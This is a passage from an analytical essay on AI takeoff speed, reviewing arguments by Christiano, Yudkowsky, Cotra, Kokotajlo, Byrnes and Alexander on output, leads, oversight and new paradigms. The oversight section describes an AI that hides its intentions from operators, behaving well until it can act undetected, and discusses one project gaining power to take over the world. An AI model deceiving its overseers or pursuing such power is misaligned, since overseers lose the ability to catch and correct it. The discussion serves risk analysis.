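Christiano chose world output because he considered it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. Yudkowsky thinks a takeoff could happen without showing up in world output at all. He mainly expects the economy to keep growing at an ordinary rate until AI suddenly kills everyone, with no earlier period of, say, 30% growth a year.

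His reason is that rules and habits keep output close to its trend while technology improves. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote in 2021, and the rest of the time went on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help. An AI that can drive a car adds nothing to output while the law keeps it off the road. If an AI could get around these institutions, output could leave its trend abruptly, even if the AI's abilities had risen smoothly. The argument gives a reason to expect a jump in output, but it doesn't show that capability will jump.

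World output is also a poor guide to how far technology has advanced when some goods are much harder to improve than others. Suppose half of all spending goes on goods that AI can make cheaper and half on goods that it can't, and people always buy the two in the same proportions. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the same basket costs 55% of what it did, so people can buy about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes its half ten thousand times cheaper, they can buy about twice as much, so the further thousandfold improvement raises output by only about 10%.

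Some of the effects people worry about most could also come before any economic boom. Faster growth across the whole economy requires new factories, new products and wide adoption, but a group with advanced AI might gain lasting political or military power sooner. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Governments might also keep their best AI secret, and then it would add little to measured output.

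In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring takeoff by physical technology instead, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields make per calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists. On what Cotra calls the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or even days. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself this quickly until machines also do the physical work this requires, such as making chips, and the same inventions then take years.

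Cotra adds that AI's cognitive abilities would rise quickly but smoothly throughout the fast scenario. People outside the AI companies would experience something closer to a graph of physical technology. They could reasonably call the takeoff sudden, and engineers inside the companies could reasonably call it continuous.

### Warning, oversight and leads

Smoothness alone does not guarantee any of the benefits that often make people find a smooth takeoff reassuring. They expect to see danger coming, to use weaker AI to supervise slightly stronger AI, and to have several competing projects, none of which can dominate the others.

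A forerunner of a fast takeoff is useful as a warning only if somebody recognises it and has enough calendar time to respond. Yudkowsky points out that an almost-critical pile of uranium and graphite existed only an hour before the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. He expects any fast takeoff to have forerunners of this kind, which people will find easily afterwards.

Whether an AI can supervise its successor depends on how much more capable the successor is. Suppose an AI can reliably check another that scores up to 10 points higher on an index of capability, and developers raise the top score by 200 points. If they produce a system 10 points better every day, the takeoff is smooth and fast. Each system can check the next, but the whole climb takes under three weeks. If they make the climb in two steps of 100 points, ten years apart, the takeoff is abrupt and slow. People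 have a decade to prepare for each new system, but its predecessor can't reliably check it. A plan that relies on AI supervisors is more promising in the first case, and a plan that relies on years of human research is more promising in the second.

The supervisors could fail even with small steps, because a small gain in an AI's ability may change its behaviour a lot. Yudkowsky compares an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean with one that can hide all of it. The first has a reason to behave well and wait, since its operators would catch it if it misbehaved, while the second has a reason to act. *takes on takeoff* notes that continuous changes in compute or investment can produce jumps in what AI does. Its reasons to care about such jumps include safety methods that stop working and less time between a warning incident and a catastrophe.

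Defenders of gradual takeoff reply that some weaker AI would probably misjudge its chances and get caught, and developers could learn from the failed attempt. That's plausible if AI systems vary in how well they judge their chances. But catching the attempt only helps if developers can fix the underlying problem and not just the behaviour they noticed.

Whether a smooth takeoff prevents one project from dominating is a question about leads. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more. His argument began with warships. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon made their replacements obsolete too. He thought that a country thirty years ahead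 of everyone else could several times have conquered the world. If progress speeds up, a shorter lead should be enough:

$$3 \text{ years} \times 10 = 0.3 \text{ years} \times 100 = 30 \text{ years of progress at the old rate}$$

Leads of four months to three years are fairly common in technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo argued that AI companies could keep secrets long enough, because neither leaks nor the pressure to earn money would speed up as much as technology.

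He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that his argument had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If the leading project has 30 secret ideas and its rival finds ten ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress speeds up and the rival finds a hundred ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader needs 300 to stay three years ahead.

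Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. These cars represent projects that each use only their own ideas. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, the comparison changes to one in which a strong wind pushes both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

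Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of fixed length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. Cotra makes the same point about the fast scenario, in which a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons. But Kokotajlo no longer assumes that such a lead would probably last. He suggested that one corporation might still gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. So the danger of a single winner depends less on whether progress is smooth than on how much of that progress the leader makes itself and can keep secret.

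Proposals about the safest kind of takeoff often combine these questions. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, comes soon. One reason is that only a few leading laboratories would have to coordinate. That is a reason to expect companies to be able to slow down, but it doesn't show that their progress would be free of jumps. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* questions whether smoothness is enough for safety, arguing with moderate confidence that ordinary people would still fare very badly over a few decades without nearly perfect safeguards. People might cope with each year's changes and still lose control as the changes add up.

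### A new paradigm

Some researchers think that language models will never become AGI, and that AGI will require a new paradigm, a method as different from today's as the Transformer was from earlier ones. From this, some people conclude that AGI is far away, and others that it will arrive suddenly.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that the arrival will be sudden. His main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple learning method that researchers haven't found and language models lack.

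Byrnes expects the new method to need very little compute, perhaps a single gaming graphics processor to train a human-level AI. Once the method produced anything impressive, he thinks researchers would need only about 0 to 30 more person-years to reach superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. The forecast *AI 2027* has this taking millions of person-years. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive zero to two years after a time when the new method still seems irrelevant. He doesn't rely on self-improvement, which he thinks would only shorten an already short period.

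Discovering such a method would be a very large innovation, but that alone wouldn't make takeoff sudden. Early guns were also a new kind of weapon, and they took centuries to improve. The argument for speed depends on the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, which needs its own support. Byrnes argues that language models get to a useful level quickly by imitating human text, whereas the new kind of AI would have to work out most things for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before it was useful at all. He compares it to AlphaZero, a later program that also learned from self-play. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human player was hard, but making it much better than that took little extra work.

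Byrnes asks anyone who expects a smoother path to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. One possible answer is that the AI's memory, or its ability to keep learning on the job, might be poor at first and improve slowly. Byrnes thinks researchers could fix such problems quickly using existing neuroscience, which includes about 100,000 papers on the details of how the brain works. This is hard to judge before anybody has built such a system.

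It's also fair to ask why nobody has found the method already, given the rewards. Byrnes concedes that valuable breakthroughs rarely arrive many years after they became possible, but gives Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as exceptions. He adds that a simple idea can still be hard to find, since many mathematical proofs that look elegant now took a lot of work to discover. Another objection is that language models might discover the method themselves, as part of a gradual process of AI improving AI. Byrnes expects them to help only the way search engines and other ordinary tools do. He also thinks it hardly matters who or what finds the method, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

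Byrnes's range of zero to two years includes two different kinds of takeoff. Imagine that the best language model scores 100 on an index and gains 10 points a year, while the new method starts at 20 and ends at 300. If the new method climbs steadily for two years, it overtakes the language model after about seven months, when both score 106. The highest score then rises by 140 points a year instead of 10, but it never jumps. If a single training run takes the new method all the way, the highest score goes from 100 to 300 at once, which is twenty years of progress at the old rate. In the two-year case, people could see the takeoff coming by watching the new method while it was still worse than the language model, though Byrnes expects that hardly anybody would be watching.

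Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and disputes that this puts it far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted $t$ years will probably last about as long again. The chance that a new paradigm arrives within the next $x$ years is then

$$P = \frac{x}{t + x}$$

The Transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. The rule is crude because it uses only the age of the current method. Alexander treats it as an upper bound on the wait, since AI now has many more researchers and AI can help them.

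Alexander predicts both when a large innovation will arrive and what it will do to the curve. He argues that AI companies won't risk abandoning language models while extra compute keeps improving them. If extra compute stops helping, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies test alternatives they already know about. They could then quickly give the best one all their compute, and progress would continue from where language models stopped, "going at the same rate".

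This argument and Byrnes's share the premise that AGI may need a large innovation, but in this one the change of paradigm produces a smooth curve, while in his it produces a sudden takeoff. They differ on how good the new method will be when it first beats the old one and how quickly it will improve after that.

There is a little evidence against the assumption that the rate will stay the same. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes the 2024 change to models that reason before they answer. As described earlier, the record on Epoch AI's index made only a small jump at that point, but then rose more than twice as fast as before. If reasoning caused this, which is uncertain, the change was bigger than Alexander's argument predicts, though far smaller than the one Byrnes expects from a method that replaces language models.
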